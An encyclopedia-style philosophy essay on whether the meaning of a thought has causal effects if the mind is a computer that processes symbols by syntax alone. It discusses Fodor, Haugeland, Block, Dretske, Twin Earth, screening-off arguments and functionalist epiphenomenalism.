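# Whether mental content has causal effects if mental processing is purely syntactic

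## What does it mean to ask whether the content of a thought causes anything?

The content of a thought is what the thought is about or means. Philosophers disagree about whether content helps to cause what people do. The question gets hard if we accept two popular ideas, that thinking is a kind of computation and that computation works on the form of symbols, not their meaning.

A person wants water rather than orange juice, so they walk to the sink rather than the refrigerator. This example comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind*, which surveys the view that the mind is a computing system. What the person wanted seems to have affected where they went. If they had wanted juice, they would have gone to the refrigerator.

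### Contents, vehicles and symbols

A mental state with content sets a condition that the world may or may not meet. The belief that the tap works is true if the tap works and false if it doesn't. A visual experience of a red sphere is accurate only if a red sphere is there. Drinking water satisfies the desire to drink water, but drinking juice does not. People ordinarily identify one another's mental states by these conditions. Someone who says that Frank wants to eat chocolate specifies what would satisfy that desire without saying anything about his brain.

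The vehicle of a content is the physical or computational item that carries it. When the word "water" is printed on a page, the vehicle is a row of ink marks and the thing represented is a liquid, and the marks need not share the liquid's properties. In *How Does Mind Matter?*, O'Brien distinguishes the representing vehicle from the represented object in this way. A thought's vehicle is presumably something in the brain, but exactly what is not settled. Mace, in *Vehicle Indeterminacy in Memory Neuroscience*, complains that researchers define vehicles loosely, as neurons, spikes, electrical or chemical processes, or other patterns of neural activity. Egan, in *How to Think about Mental Content*, adds that a vehicle is not simply a type of physical state, because describing it as a symbol or a node in a network already abstracts from much of the physical detail.

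Symbols have syntactic properties, which one can identify without saying what the symbols mean. For example, the word "water" has five letters and begins with a "w". Symbols also have semantic properties, which concern meaning. For example, "water" refers to a liquid, and the sentence "water is wet" is true. Someone who knows no English could check the spelling of that sentence by comparing its letters with a list of shapes, but could not tell whether it is true.

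The computational theory of mind holds that the mind is literally a computing system, usually modelled as a Turing machine, the idealised device Alan Turing described in 1936. The machine reads and writes symbols on a tape, and its next step depends only on its internal state and the symbol under its scanner. The philosopher Jerry Fodor combined this model with the old idea that people think in an inner language. In Fodor's version, the mental words JOHN, LOVES and MARY combine into the mental sentence JOHN LOVES MARY, and believing or wanting something means standing in a certain relation to such a sentence. On this account, wanting water involves having a mental sentence containing a word for water and processing that sentence in the way characteristic of desires.

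Most philosophers who hold the classical form of the theory add that the processing depends on the syntactic properties of the symbols and not on their semantic ones. If syntax determines every step, meaning can seem to have no causal effect. Harbecke and Shagrir (2026), in *From Computational Indeterminacy to the Causal Relevance of Mental Content*, call this inference the sensitivity argument. They accept for the sake of argument that computation is insensitive to content, but deny that content is therefore causally irrelevant. To judge whether they are right, we need to know what it would mean for content to be causally irrelevant.

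### Causing something in virtue of a property

Philosophers have long asked whether a desire can cause a bodily movement at all. Descartes held that the mind is a substance without size or shape. In 1643 Princess Elisabeth of Bohemia asked him how such a thing could move a body, given that pushing seems to require contact. Most philosophers now avoid the difficulty by holding that every particular mental event is a physical event, a view called the token identity theory. If a person's desire for water on a particular occasion is an event in the brain, then how it moves the legs is no more puzzling than how any other brain event moves the body.

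Nearly everyone who argues about mental content grants that mental events cause physical ones. Some people do dispute this. The psychologist Daniel Wegner argued from experiments that conscious willing is a by-product of the unconscious processes that cause our actions, and a few philosophers deny that reasons explain actions by causing them. But the debate about content is mainly over which properties of a mental event are responsible for its physical effects.

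The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* (2003) illustrates the point with a square paperweight dropped into soft clay. The paperweight leaves a square dent because it is square, and a deep one because it is heavy. Its colour and price contribute nothing. If the paperweight is green, though, the landing of the square thing and the landing of the green thing are the same event. Philosophers use the Latin word "qua", meaning "as", to specify which property matters to the effect, so they say the paperweight made a square dent qua square, not qua green.

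A property of a cause can also matter to one feature of an effect and not to another, as the paperweight's mass matters to the depth of the dent but not to its outline. For this reason the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* treats causal relevance as a four-place relation between a cause *c*, an effect *e*, a property *F* of the cause and a property *G* of the effect. *F* is causally relevant to *G* when *c* makes *e* have *G* in virtue of *c*'s having *F*. So anyone who asks whether the content of the desire for water mattered has to say what it might have mattered to, such as the contraction of certain leg muscles or the walk's being an attempt to get water. Several defences of content depend on choosing the right *G*.

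A true causal statement can mention an irrelevant property. In another of the Internet Encyclopedia's examples, Alice sneezes and Bob catches her cold. The sneeze was both a loud noise and an emission of a virus, so it is true that the loud noise gave Bob a cold, even though a silent sneeze with the same virus would also have infected him. "The desire for water sent this person to the sink" might be true only in that way. The sentence picks out the right event, but the property it mentions may have had no part in the result.

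The philosopher Fred Dretske gave the example of a soprano who sings a plea on a high note and shatters a glass. Her words have a meaning, but Dretske wrote in his 1988 book that "their meaning is irrelevant to their having this effect" (quoted in *Dretske and the causality of reasons*). The glass broke because of the pitch and loudness of the sound, and nonsense syllables sung at the same pitch and loudness would have broken it too. The meaning was epiphenomenal, which means that it was a property of the event that broke the glass but made no difference to what followed.

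The worry is that thoughts affect people the way the soprano's plea affected the glass. The desire for water is a brain event with physical properties, a content and, if the computational theory is right, syntactic properties. It caused the walk to the sink. If it did so only because of its physical or syntactic properties, then the fact that it was a desire for *water* was as irrelevant to the walk as the meaning of the soprano's plea was to the breakage.

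Donald Davidson, whose work in the 1970s set off much of the modern discussion, rejected this question. He held that events cause other events, but not "as" one thing or another. On his view, mental and physical are two ways of describing an event, so asking whether the desire caused the walk as a mental event or as a physical one makes no more sense than asking whether it did so under an English description or a German one. Critics, including Jaegwon Kim, replied that Davidson had missed the point, since nobody denied that the event was a cause. The paperweight example supports the critics. However the event is described, changing the paperweight's shape would have changed the dent, and changing its colour would not have. A theory of causation has to account for that difference, even if it avoids talk of properties.

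O'Brien distinguishes the content problem from two other reasons to doubt that the mental makes a difference. One is Elisabeth's puzzle. The other is a general worry about higher-level properties, which a thing has by having some lower-level property, its realizer. The worry is that the realizer does all the causing. If so, the higher-level properties would have no effects, and this would apply to pains as well as beliefs, and to many of the properties that biologists and geologists study. The content problem is narrower because it concerns only states with content, and it would remain even if someone showed that higher-level properties in general can have effects.

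Psychologists and economists explain what people do by citing what they think, as when an economist attributes a movement in the market to traders' beliefs about next month's oil price. If content makes no causal difference, they are citing the wrong property of the cause. The question also matters for agency and responsibility, because a wink differs from a blink in having an intention behind it, and people blame one another for what they do intentionally. It is hard to see why this difference should matter so much if the content of the intention played no part in causing the movement.

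### Efficacy, relevance and explanation

Philosophers who agree that content "matters" may still disagree, because the word covers claims of very different strength. Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit reserve "causal efficacy" for the properties that produce an effect, and use "causal relevance" for a weaker status that higher-level properties can have. (Usage varies, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy speaks of the efficacy of events and the relevance of properties.) In *The Program Model, Difference-makers, and the Exclusion Problem*, Pettit says that a higher-level property has this weaker status when it "programs for" an effect. It does so just in case its actual realizer gives rise to a realizer of the effect, and any other possible realizer at that level would have done the same.

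Suppose that a shelf holds up to 20 kilograms and collapses under a load of 23. The load's specific weight of 23 kilograms produced the collapse. Weighing over 20 kilograms is a higher-level property, which the load would also have had at 22 or 30 kilograms. In Jackson and Pettit's terms, this property did not produce the collapse but programmed for it, because any load over 20 kilograms would have brought the shelf down. Their model likewise allows that a neural state alone moves the person's legs on the walk to the sink. The content of the desire is relevant if any neural state that could have realized a desire for water in this person would have led to the sink.

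Someone who feared that content is causally idle may feel that Jackson and Pettit have conceded the point and only changed the vocabulary. Others find their account sufficient, because they think that physical properties produce the effects and that content was never needed for that.

Explanatory relevance can be weaker still. A property has it if citing the property helps explain why the effect occurred, which leaves open whether the property plays any causal role. Egan has argued that the mathematical function a vehicle computes is sufficient to explain a cognitive capacity, and that attributions of content serve heuristic purposes, such as connecting the theory to what its readers originally wanted to know. *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience* (2025) argues instead that content is a genuine part of the explanation in some areas of cognitive neuroscience. Even if that is right, causal relevance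 follows only if the explanation is causal. According to *Dretske and the causality of reasons*, Dretske held that reasons are relevant to explaining behaviour only if they are causally relevant to it.

### Wide and narrow content

In 1975 Hilary Putnam gave a famous argument that the contents of a person's thoughts do not depend only on what goes on inside that person. He imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that is just like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers and taps, which looks and tastes like water, is not H₂O but a different compound, abbreviated XYZ. Oscar lives on Earth, and a duplicate who is the same in every internal respect lives on Twin Earth (ignoring the fact that human bodies are mostly water). Putnam argued that Oscar's word "water" refers to H₂O and his twin's to XYZ. If Oscar pointed at a glass of XYZ and said "that is water", he would therefore be wrong, though his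 twin would be right to say the same thing about it at home.

In 1982, Tyler Burge extended Putnam's argument from words to thoughts. He argued that when Oscar thinks that water is thirst-quenching, Twin Oscar has a thought with a different content, though nothing inside the two thinkers accounts for the difference. Content that depends in this way on a thinker's surroundings or history is called wide content, and externalism is the view that mental content is at least sometimes wide.

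Narrow content is content that all internal duplicates share. Some philosophers, including Tim Crane and Gabriel Segal, think that all content is narrow. They hold that Oscar and Twin Oscar think the same thing, because both are thinking about a more general kind of stuff that includes H₂O and XYZ. More moderate philosophers accept wide content and look for a narrow component as well. Fodor once proposed that this component is a function from contexts to truth conditions, which yields a condition about H₂O when the context is Earth and one about XYZ when it is Twin Earth. A common complaint, which O'Brien reports, is that a person who thinks of an apple is thinking of a fruit and not of a function. The complaint has some force. The twins may share a rule for getting from a context to a content, but the rule on its own does not seem to be about anything.

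When Oscar and Twin Oscar get thirsty, they make the same movements to reach their sinks, although Oscar wants water and Twin Oscar wants XYZ. This raises a separate causal problem for wide content. On the common assumption that syntactic properties depend only on what is inside the thinker, their thoughts also have the same syntax. It follows that syntax does not determine wide content, and that a machine that worked by syntax alone would go through the same steps on either planet.

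## How can a machine that responds only to symbol shapes respect what the symbols mean?

A machine that works by syntax alone goes through the same steps whatever its symbols mean. But human thought mostly respects meaning. Someone who believes the museum is closed on Tuesdays, and that today is Tuesday, will usually conclude that the museum is closed today, which must be true if both beliefs are. Anyone who thinks the mind is a syntactic machine has to explain how it can respect meaning in this way, and the usual explanation starts from nineteenth-century logic.

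### From formal proof to computing machines

Geometry long relied partly on intuition. Euclid's parallel postulate holds that exactly one line parallel to a given line passes through any point not on that line. The postulate seemed too obvious to deny, but in the nineteenth century mathematicians found consistent geometries in which it is false. According to an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the computational theory of mind, this discovery led Gottlob Frege, David Hilbert and others to look for a way of reasoning that made every assumption explicit.

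In 1879 Frege published a formal language for this purpose. One can identify the expressions of such a language by their shapes alone and state its rules of inference in the same terms. The symbols may have intended meanings, but someone checking a proof does not need to know them. The checker only has to confirm that the rules allow a line of that shape, given the shapes of the earlier lines. Hilbert, who reconstructed geometry in this way, treated formal reasoning as a game played with symbols. (The method has limits. Kurt Gödel later proved that no consistent system of this kind can prove all the truths of arithmetic.)

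Turing based his 1936 machine on what people do when they calculate by rote with pencil and paper. He argued that a machine could carry out any such procedure. Following a formal rule is one, because it only requires comparing and copying shapes. Frege and Hilbert had already shown how to connect semantics with syntax, and Turing's work added the link from syntax to causation.

### A device that draws conclusions

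Suppose a device has a tape with sentences printed on it and follows one rule: whenever the tape contains both "P" and "if P then Q", write "Q". At first the tape contains just those two sentences. The device scans the tape until it reaches a sentence that begins with the shape "if". It copies the shape between "if" and "then", which is "P", and compares the copy with each of the other sentences. When it finds a match, it copies whatever comes after "then", which is "Q", onto an empty part of the tape.

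One could say that the device reads the sentences, but this does not mean it understands them. Reading in this sense is only telling symbols apart by their type and position, as the philosopher John Haugeland explained in *Artificial Intelligence: The Very Idea* (1985).

Now let "P" mean that today is Tuesday and "Q" that the museum is closed. Logicians count "if P then Q" as false when P is true and Q is false, and as true in the other three cases:

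| P | Q | if P then Q | Are both premises true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | yes |
| true | false | false | no |
| false | true | true | no |
| false | false | true | no |

Both premises are true only in the first row, where Q is also true, so the rule never leads from true premises to a false conclusion. In ordinary English, an "if" sentence may need more than this table requires to be true, such as some connection between Tuesdays and the museum's closing. The rule still works on that reading because the sentence is still false when P is true and Q is false, and only that row could have been a counterexample.

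A rule that never leads from truths to a falsehood is sound, or truth-preserving. Haugeland (1981), in *Semantic engines*, defines this for a whole system of rules: if every sentence so far is true, then any sentence that the rules allow one to add is also true. Logicians often write the general condition like this:

If Γ ⊢ φ, then Γ ⊨ φ.

Here Γ is a set of sentences and φ is a sentence. "Γ ⊢ φ" means that one can derive φ from Γ by the rules, which depends only on the shapes of the symbols. "Γ ⊨ φ" means that φ is true under every interpretation that makes all the sentences in Γ true, where words such as "if" keep their usual meaning. Soundness means that Γ ⊨ φ whenever Γ ⊢ φ, so it connects a fact about shapes with a fact about meanings.

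The guarantee also holds over any number of steps. In Haugeland's words, "if you take care of the syntax, the semantics will take care of itself". If the starting sentences are true, the first step can only add another truth, so the second step also starts from truths, and so on.

### Syntactic engines and semantic engines

Ned Block, in *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*, explains how a similar match allows a machine to add. Consider a circuit that adds two binary digits. If its inputs are the numerals "1" and "1", its output is the numeral "10". If they are "0" and "1", its output is "1". Block calls this mapping from numerals to numerals the symbol function. There is also a mapping from numbers to numbers, the semantic function, which takes one and one to two, and zero and one to one. Write *f* for the symbol function and ⟦*a*⟧ for the number that the numeral *a* stands for. Then,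 for any two digits *a* and *b*,

⟦*f*(*a*, *b*)⟧ = ⟦*a*⟧ + ⟦*b*⟧.

For example, *f* maps "1" and "1" to "10", which stands for two in binary, and one plus one is two. Block argues that this match explains how a device that only handles numerals can add numbers.

The philosopher John Searle objected that such matches are easy to find. Someone could label two features of a wall "0" and "1", label a feature of the wall a moment later "1", and claim that the wall had added zero and one. Block replies that the match has to cover every sum the machine could have performed, as well as the one it did. The wall fails this test because nothing about it ensures that it would have produced the right result for a different sum.

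Block thinks the brain works like the adder, but with a much wider range of symbols. In an example he admits is crude, people avoid swimming in shark-infested water because the brain's symbol for sharks produces its symbol for danger. On this view, evolution and learning have brought the causal relations among the brain's symbols into line with the rational relations among their meanings.

Block calls this the idea of the brain as "a syntactic engine driving a semantic engine", and credits both terms to the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A syntactic engine is a device whose steps depend only on the forms of its symbols. Haugeland and Dennett use "semantic engine" differently. For Haugeland, it is an automatic formal system with an interpretation under which its symbols keep making sense as long as it follows its formal rules. The inference device and the adder both qualify. For Dennett, a semantic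 engine would have to respond to meaning itself, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that he thinks this impossible. Dennett wrote in *Self-Portrait* (1994) that brains can at most be "syntactic engines that can mimic the competence of semantic engines". So a brain could be a semantic engine in Haugeland's sense even if none of its steps depended on meaning.

### Fodor's argument from rational thought

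Fodor (1980), in *Methodological Solipsism Considered as a Research Strategy in Cognitive Psychology*, required psychological theories to meet a formality condition, which holds that mental processes have access only to the formal properties of mental representations. By formal properties he meant any that are not semantic. He admitted that this was imprecise, since nobody has a complete list of semantic properties, and said that formal operations apply to symbols in terms of their "shapes". He also counted as formal some operations that are not obviously syntactic, such as rotating a mental image.

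Fodor illustrated the condition with a program by the computer scientist Terry Winograd that answered questions and carried out orders about a collection of blocks. The blocks did not exist, but Winograd had set up the machine's memory to contain the data it would have held if there had been blocks to perceive and move. Fodor said that all the machine's beliefs were false and that this made no difference to how it ran.

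In another of Fodor's examples, a machine answers a question about baseball by printing that Robin Roberts won 28 games. Fodor denied that the machine refers to Roberts by doing so. But a person who thinks that Roberts won 28 games is thinking about Roberts, so something other than formal operations must give the thought its content. Fodor suggested that this was probably some causal relation between the thinker and Roberts. The formality condition therefore concerns what drives thinking, and leaves open what makes a thought about one thing rather than another.

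In his 1987 book *Psychosemantics*, Fodor used these ideas to argue for the computational theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's current entry presents the argument as an inference to the best explanation. Thinking tends to respect semantic relations, as when people reason from true premises to true conclusions. Formal logic shows that manipulating symbols by their syntax can also respect those relations, and computer science shows how to build physical machines that do this. If the mind is a syntax-driven machine, we can explain why thought is often rational using only causes accepted in the physical sciences.

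Fodor and Haugeland wanted to avoid positing an inner interpreter. Rules of reasoning apply to thoughts because of what the thoughts mean, so applying the rules can seem to require something in the head that understands the thoughts. But that interpreter would also have to think, and its thinking would need the same explanation. The inference device avoids this regress because comparing shapes takes no understanding.

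The argument shows that a causal process can also be good reasoning. The earlier Stanford entry therefore calls it a "compatibility proof", and adds that such a proof is only weak evidence that the human mind works this way. Fodor tried to show that it does by arguing that computational theories were the only serious accounts of cognition available.

It is also unclear how much of thought the argument covers. Bogdan (1989), in *Does Semantics Run the Psyche?*, grants that a person who thinks that P, and that P entails Q, may come to think that Q because of how these contents are related. He doubts that most thinking is like this. People in a conversation act on what they hear if it is new or important to them, though the same words would have meant the same thing if they had been old news. Soundness does not ensure that a thought is new or important, because a sound device could fill its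 tape with useless truths. Haugeland likewise thought that people are much more than truth-preservers, and that nobody had a precise account of what it is for a system's behaviour to make sense in general. Fodor's explanation is therefore most convincing for the kinds of reasoning that logicians have formalized. Fodor wrote in 2000 that it had not occurred to him that anyone could take the computational theory for a very large part of the truth about the mind.

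### Why a match between form and meaning may not be enough

Suppose we change what the inference device's letters mean, so that "P" means that Oscar is thirsty and "Q" means that Oscar is grumpy. The device still makes the same comparisons in the same order and writes the same shape. If Oscar is thirsty but not grumpy, then "if P then Q" is false on the new reading and the device writes a falsehood.

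We can also change the meaning of "if" and "then" so that "if P then Q" means that at least one of P and Q is true. The rule that infers Q from P and "if P then Q" is now unsound, because when P is true and Q is false, both premises are true and the conclusion is false. The device still runs as before, so what the symbols mean affects whether the rule is sound but not what the device does.

A simple electronic gate shows the same thing. The gate has two inputs and one output, each of which can be at a high or a low voltage, and its output is high only when both inputs are high. To describe it as computing a logical function, we have to decide which voltage stands for 1 (true) and which for 0 (false). Block draws one gate made of electrical switches and another made of cats and mice, and for each he has to state which condition counts as 1. Here are the four possible inputs to the electronic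 gate under both choices:

| Input voltages | Output voltage | If high means 1 | If low means 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| low, high | low | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| high, low | low | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

If high means 1, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so the gate computes AND. If low means 1, the output is 1 when at least one input is 1, so the gate computes OR. The second reading swaps every 1 for a 0, and an AND gate with its inputs and output negated is an OR gate, because "not (not A and not B)" is equivalent to "A or B". In both cases the voltages and the causal relations among them are identical. (Some philosophers think that content helps to settle what a system's syntax or computation is in the first place, as the title of Crane (1990), *The Language of Thought: No Syntax Without Semantics*,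 suggests.)

Some interpretations are still better than others. Haugeland imagines a machine that prints strings such as "84-1x5=". Under one assignment of numbers and operations to its fifteen symbols, this string means that 2 × 6 = 7 ÷ 9, which is false, as are the other strings. Under another, it means that 8 − 4 = 3 + 1, and all the other strings are true as well. Most of the more than a trillion possible assignments yield gibberish. Haugeland concludes that an interpretation on which the strings are true picks out a genuine relation between the machine and arithmetic, because someone who knows the interpretation can use facts about numbers to predict what the machine will print. But a relation can support predictions without being causal, just as a barometer's reading helps to predict a storm but does not help to cause it.

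So if a person's mental symbols are related to their contents in the same way the device's sentences are, we can explain why the person's thinking is reliable. But we have not yet shown that the contents help cause any step of that thinking.

Fodor thought the match was enough. In the 1980 paper, he argued that beliefs with different contents can have different effects because they involve formally different symbols, and he saw no other way their effects could differ. He allowed for exceptions, such as two people who both think "Lake Erie is wet" about different lakes with the same name. But usually, a desire for juice differs in form from a desire for water, so it can send a person to the refrigerator instead of the sink. The current Stanford entry reports that in work published in 1990, Fodor added that mental states affect one another in accordance with their contents because syntactic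 processes implement mental ones. On this view, syntax is the means by which states with content have their effects, so it does not compete with content. Fodor supported the view with an account of psychological laws.

The same entry raises a doubt with the example of a car's shadow. As a car drives along a road, its shadow moves in a regular way, and one could predict the shadow's next position from its current one. But the shadow's position at one moment does not cause its position at the next. The contents of a person's thoughts could follow one another with similar regularity, even if only the syntax had causal effects.

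Comparing content to a car's shadow is unfair to Fodor in one respect. The shadow is a different thing from the car, whereas the belief that has the content is the same state that has the syntax, and that state does cause the next one. This does not settle which of the state's properties are responsible for its effects. To show that content contributes to them, unlike the colour of the green paperweight, Fodor needs more than a match between form and content.

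## Why would content be idle if syntax does the work?

A critic can accept everything Fodor said about the match between form and meaning and still hold that meaning has no effect on what a person thinks next. The critic's argument runs as follows:

1. Each step of mental processing happens in virtue of the syntactic properties of symbols.
2. If we keep those syntactic properties fixed and change what the symbols mean, every step stays the same.
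3. A property is causally relevant to an effect only if changing it, while keeping the rival properties fixed, would change the effect.
4. So content is not causally relevant to any step of mental processing.

The inference device illustrates premise 2, because it wrote "Q" whether "P" meant that today is Tuesday or that Oscar is thirsty. Oscar and his twin also illustrate it, if their thoughts about water have the same syntax but different content. The conclusion is only about steps of processing, but if those steps determine which muscles contract, content makes no difference to the contractions either.

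Premise 1 is less clear than it looks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several ways philosophers put it: that computation is "sensitive" only to syntax, that it has "access" only to syntax, or that semantic properties affect it only as "mediated" by syntactic ones. These may not be equivalent, because the third allows content to affect processing by way of syntax.

### The screening-off test

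Premise 3 relies on a test that philosophers of science call screening off. Beakley (2002) explains it with a barometer in *Is There a Problem with Mental Causation?* Suppose the chance of rain on a given day is 10%, but rises to 75% when atmospheric pressure drops. The needle of a working barometer falls whenever the pressure drops, so a falling needle is just as good a sign of rain. To find out which one matters, we have to separate them. If someone holds the needle up while the pressure drops, the chance of rain is still 75%. If someone pushes the needle down while the pressure is steady, rain is much less likely.

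In general, X screens off Y from Z when

P(Z | X and Y) = P(Z | X) ≠ P(Z | Y),

where P(Z | X) is the probability of Z given X. Here X is the drop in pressure, Y is the falling needle and Z is rain.

According to the critic, once we know a symbol's syntax, learning its content does not change the probability of the next step of processing. Content alone is a worse guide to that step than syntax. Suppose someone admires Mark Twain's books but does not know that Twain's real name was Samuel Clemens. If the content of a name is just the person it refers to, this reader's mental words for Twain and Clemens have the same content. But only the word for Twain leads the reader to go to the bookshop when a new edition comes out.

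The test is known to fail when the property we keep fixed is the means by which the tested property has its effects, rather than a rival cause. For example, turning up a thermostat warms a room only by making the boiler run. If we keep the boiler's output fixed, the thermostat makes no further difference to the temperature, even though turning it up was a cause of the warmth. Fodor thinks that syntax is the means by which states with content have their effects, so he would not accept the test as it stands.

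Ernest LePore and Barry Loewer objected that a test of this kind is too strict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains their objection with the example of Gus, who decides to turn on a light and flips the switch. If the event in Gus's brain had kept its physical properties but had not been a decision to turn on the light, he would still have flipped the switch. LePore and Loewer granted this, but pointed out that, other things being equal, he would also have flipped it if the event had been the same decision with different physical properties. Each set of properties screens off the other, so the test would make the physical properties idle too, which hardly anyone wants to conclude.

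Louise Antony replied that Davidson, whose view LePore and Loewer were defending, could not say this. Davidson denied that strict laws govern the mental, and Antony argued that on his view nothing determines what Gus's decision would have caused if its physical properties had been different.

The inference device suggests that syntax and content are not symmetrical either. Suppose its tape contains "P" and "if R then Q", where "R" means the same as "P". The two sentences still entail that Q, but the device finds no matching shapes and writes nothing. Changing a shape while keeping the content has stopped a step, whereas changing the content while keeping the shapes never does. (If we replace every "P" on the tape with "R", the device does write "Q". LePore and Loewer's point therefore holds for some changes of form and fails for others.)

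### Where the replies disagree with the argument

In *The Causal Relevance of Content to Computation*, Rescorla rejects premise 1 because he denies that digital computation is the formal manipulation of syntax. Most other defenders of content accept premise 1 and object to a later step in the argument.

| Reply | What it disputes | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Content helps to define computation | Premise 1, and in some versions premise 2 | A system's symbols or operations depend partly on what they mean |
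| Psychological laws | Premise 3 | A law can connect a content with an effect even if syntactic processes implement the law |
| Counterfactual and interventionist tests | Premise 3 | A fair test changes the content without freezing everything that realizes it |
| Structuring causes | Premise 3 | Content may explain why a symbol came to have its present effects, which a test on the finished system misses |
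| Wide behaviour | The move from steps of processing to behaviour | The behaviour to explain is getting water, and not just a set of muscle contractions |
| Real patterns | Premise 3, or the importance of the conclusion | Talk of content picks out regularities that a description of the syntax misses |

A different argument concerns whether higher-level properties can have effects when physical causes are already sufficient. It casts doubt on the effects of syntax as well as content, whereas the argument above assumes that syntax has effects.

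### Patterns without influence

The car's shadow shows how the conclusion could be true even though thoughts follow one another sensibly. Suppose the car passes under a tree and its shadow disappears into the shade. When the car comes out, its shadow is where it would have been without the tree. Losing the earlier shadow makes no difference to the later one, because the car's position and the direction of the light determine where each shadow falls. If the sun had been lower, the shadow would have been longer, but the car would have moved in the same way.

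The critic thinks contents are like this. A psychologist could find that people reliably make inferences like the one about the museum, and use this to predict their conclusions. The regularity would hold even if only the syntax of each belief helped produce the next.

Nineteenth-century philosophers used similar images for the view that mental events have no effects. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in 1874 Thomas Huxley compared mental events to a steam whistle that contributes nothing to a locomotive's work. In 1879 William James, who rejected the view, compared them to a shadow that has no effect on the steps of the traveller it accompanies. The worry about content is narrower, because the critic grants that beliefs cause other beliefs.

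Block thinks evolution and learning fitted the brain's symbols to their meanings. If so, the match between a symbol's form and its content needs an explanation, and content might be part of that explanation. The comparison with a car and its shadow also leaves this out, since nobody plans a car's route so that its shadow will fall in the right places.

### Content as a causal role

The screening-off argument assumes that content can change while syntax stays the same. One way to rule this out is to define content by functional role, meaning a symbol's typical causes and effects. On this view, a mental word is about water because it is activated by causes such as thirst and the sight of taps, and leads to actions such as walking to sinks. Any symbol that plays the same role in the same program then has the same content.

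Content defined by functional role cannot fail this test, because we cannot change the content while keeping the syntax and program fixed. The conditional probability P(Z | W) is P(Z and W) divided by P(W). If W is "this syntax and this program, but a different content", then P(W) is zero and the ratio is undefined.

But there is a second difficulty, which Block (1990), in *Can the mind change the world?*, raised for properties defined in this way. The standard example comes from Molière, who made fun of doctors for explaining that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue". A pill is dormitive if it has some property that typically causes sleep:

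*x* is dormitive if and only if there is a property *P* such that *x* has *P*, and *P* typically causes sleep.

Suppose a pill contains a sedative whose chemical structure causes sleep. It follows by logic alone that the pill has a second property, that of having some property that causes sleep. It would be odd if this second property also helped put anyone to sleep. According to Beakley, Block understands functional properties in the same way, as properties of having some lower-level properties that stand in certain causal relations. Beakley adds that Block finds it unacceptable to count both levels as causes, because the effect would then have more causes than it needs. If wanting water is having some state or other that typically causes people to go to the sink, then the state that fills this role seems to be the only cause of their going there.

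This is an awkward result for functionalists, who define mental states by their causal roles. Crane points out in *Mental Causation and Mental Reality* that, on their view, mental states are real only if they have effects. If the argument is right, the properties functionalists define are the wrong kind to have effects.

Beebee (2017), in *Epiphenomenalism for Functionalists*, thinks this problem is harder than the familiar worry that one mental property can have many physical realizers. She argues that if we count functional properties as causally relevant, we must also count many that plainly are not. Suppose Jagbir smiles at Jake, and Jake smiles back. Jagbir then also has the property of smiling or climbing Everest. If she had done neither, Jake would not have smiled, but nobody thinks this property made him smile. Beebee also imagines a cat called Fang standing on the "k" key of her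 keyboard. She defines a "letter-maker" as something in a state that is typically due in part to her presence at the computer and typically makes a letter appear on her screen. Fang is then a letter-maker, but that is not why a "k" appears. She concludes that treating such properties as causally relevant counts the same cause twice.

### Can a property defined by its effects still matter?

One reply is that a cause is still a cause when we describe it by its effect. "The cause of the fire caused the fire" is uninformative, but it is true if the fire had a cause, such as a dropped match. Likewise, a desire for water can cause a walk to the sink even if we identify the desire by its tendency to cause such walks. This is right about events, but the dispute is about which properties of events give them their effects, and the match did not start the fire in virtue of being its cause.

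Other replies concern how tightly a functional property is connected to its effects. Many philosophers agree with Hume that causes and effects are only contingently connected, so that either could have occurred without the other. Robert Rupert argued that functional properties seem to violate this rule, because a state has one only if it has the right effects. A functionalist can answer that the definition mentions only typical effects. A sleeping pill can fail to work on someone who has drunk a lot of coffee, so its working last night was still contingent. One could also deny that causal connections must be contingent. Beebee thinks that loosening the connection is not enough, because Jagbir's smiling or climbing Everest does not entail that Jake smiles, yet it still does not seem to be what made Jake smile.

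A more promising reply is that functional properties may figure in laws about effects that their definitions do not mention. Suppose we define dormitive drugs only as those that cause sleep, and researchers find that dormitive drugs of many chemical kinds also impair memory. We could not have learned this from the definition. Similarly, if we define the desire for water by its links to thirst and drinking, it is an empirical question whether people who want water pay less attention to other things. If they do, content would be connected to some of its effects as causes ordinarily are, but this would not show that it is relevant to the effects in its definition, such as drinking.

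The reply works only if the states that share a role have something else in common. In *Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back*, Block (1996) discusses an argument by Jaegwon Kim that shows why. Suppose ibuprofen has helped 50,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis. All of them also have the property of having arthritis or lupus, but their cases are no evidence that ibuprofen helps people with lupus. Block suggests that Kim thinks the different physical states that could realize pain are only superficially alike, as are substances that cause sleep. If desires for water were alike only in that way, finding that some of them distract people would give us little reason to expect the same of others.

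Beebee instead argues that functionalists could accept that functional properties are epiphenomenal. Mental events would still cause behaviour, and their mental properties could still be useful in practice and add something to explanations. This would disappoint someone who wanted the content of a desire to help cause a walk to the sink, but it might not disappoint someone who only wanted to know why it is worth asking what people believe and want.

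### Leaving content out of psychology

Some philosophers accept that content is idle and conclude that scientific psychology should do without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes this view to Stephen Stich (1983) and Hartry Field (2001). They ask what a psychologist would gain by mentioning content after fully describing the syntactic processing, and they recommend purely syntactic models, though they do not deny that mental states have content. Paul Churchland, by contrast, is an eliminativist who wants neuroscience to replace psychology that uses content.

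Stich's further reason was the principle of psychological autonomy, according to Schweizer's *Cognitive Computation sans Representation*. Under this principle, the properties relevant to explaining a person psychologically must depend only on that person's current, internal physical properties. Wide content fails this condition because it can differ between two people who are internally identical.

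Schweizer argues that the computational theory gives us strong reason to reject the idea that content is what distinguishes minds from other systems. By definition, a computational procedure in the mathematical sense can be carried out without knowing what its symbols mean. Schweizer also describes a simple machine that computes whether strings of symbols obey the rules of a formal grammar, even though the symbols represent nothing. He infers that content is an addition to computation, and that the physical mechanism carrying out the computation accounts for all of the system's behaviour.

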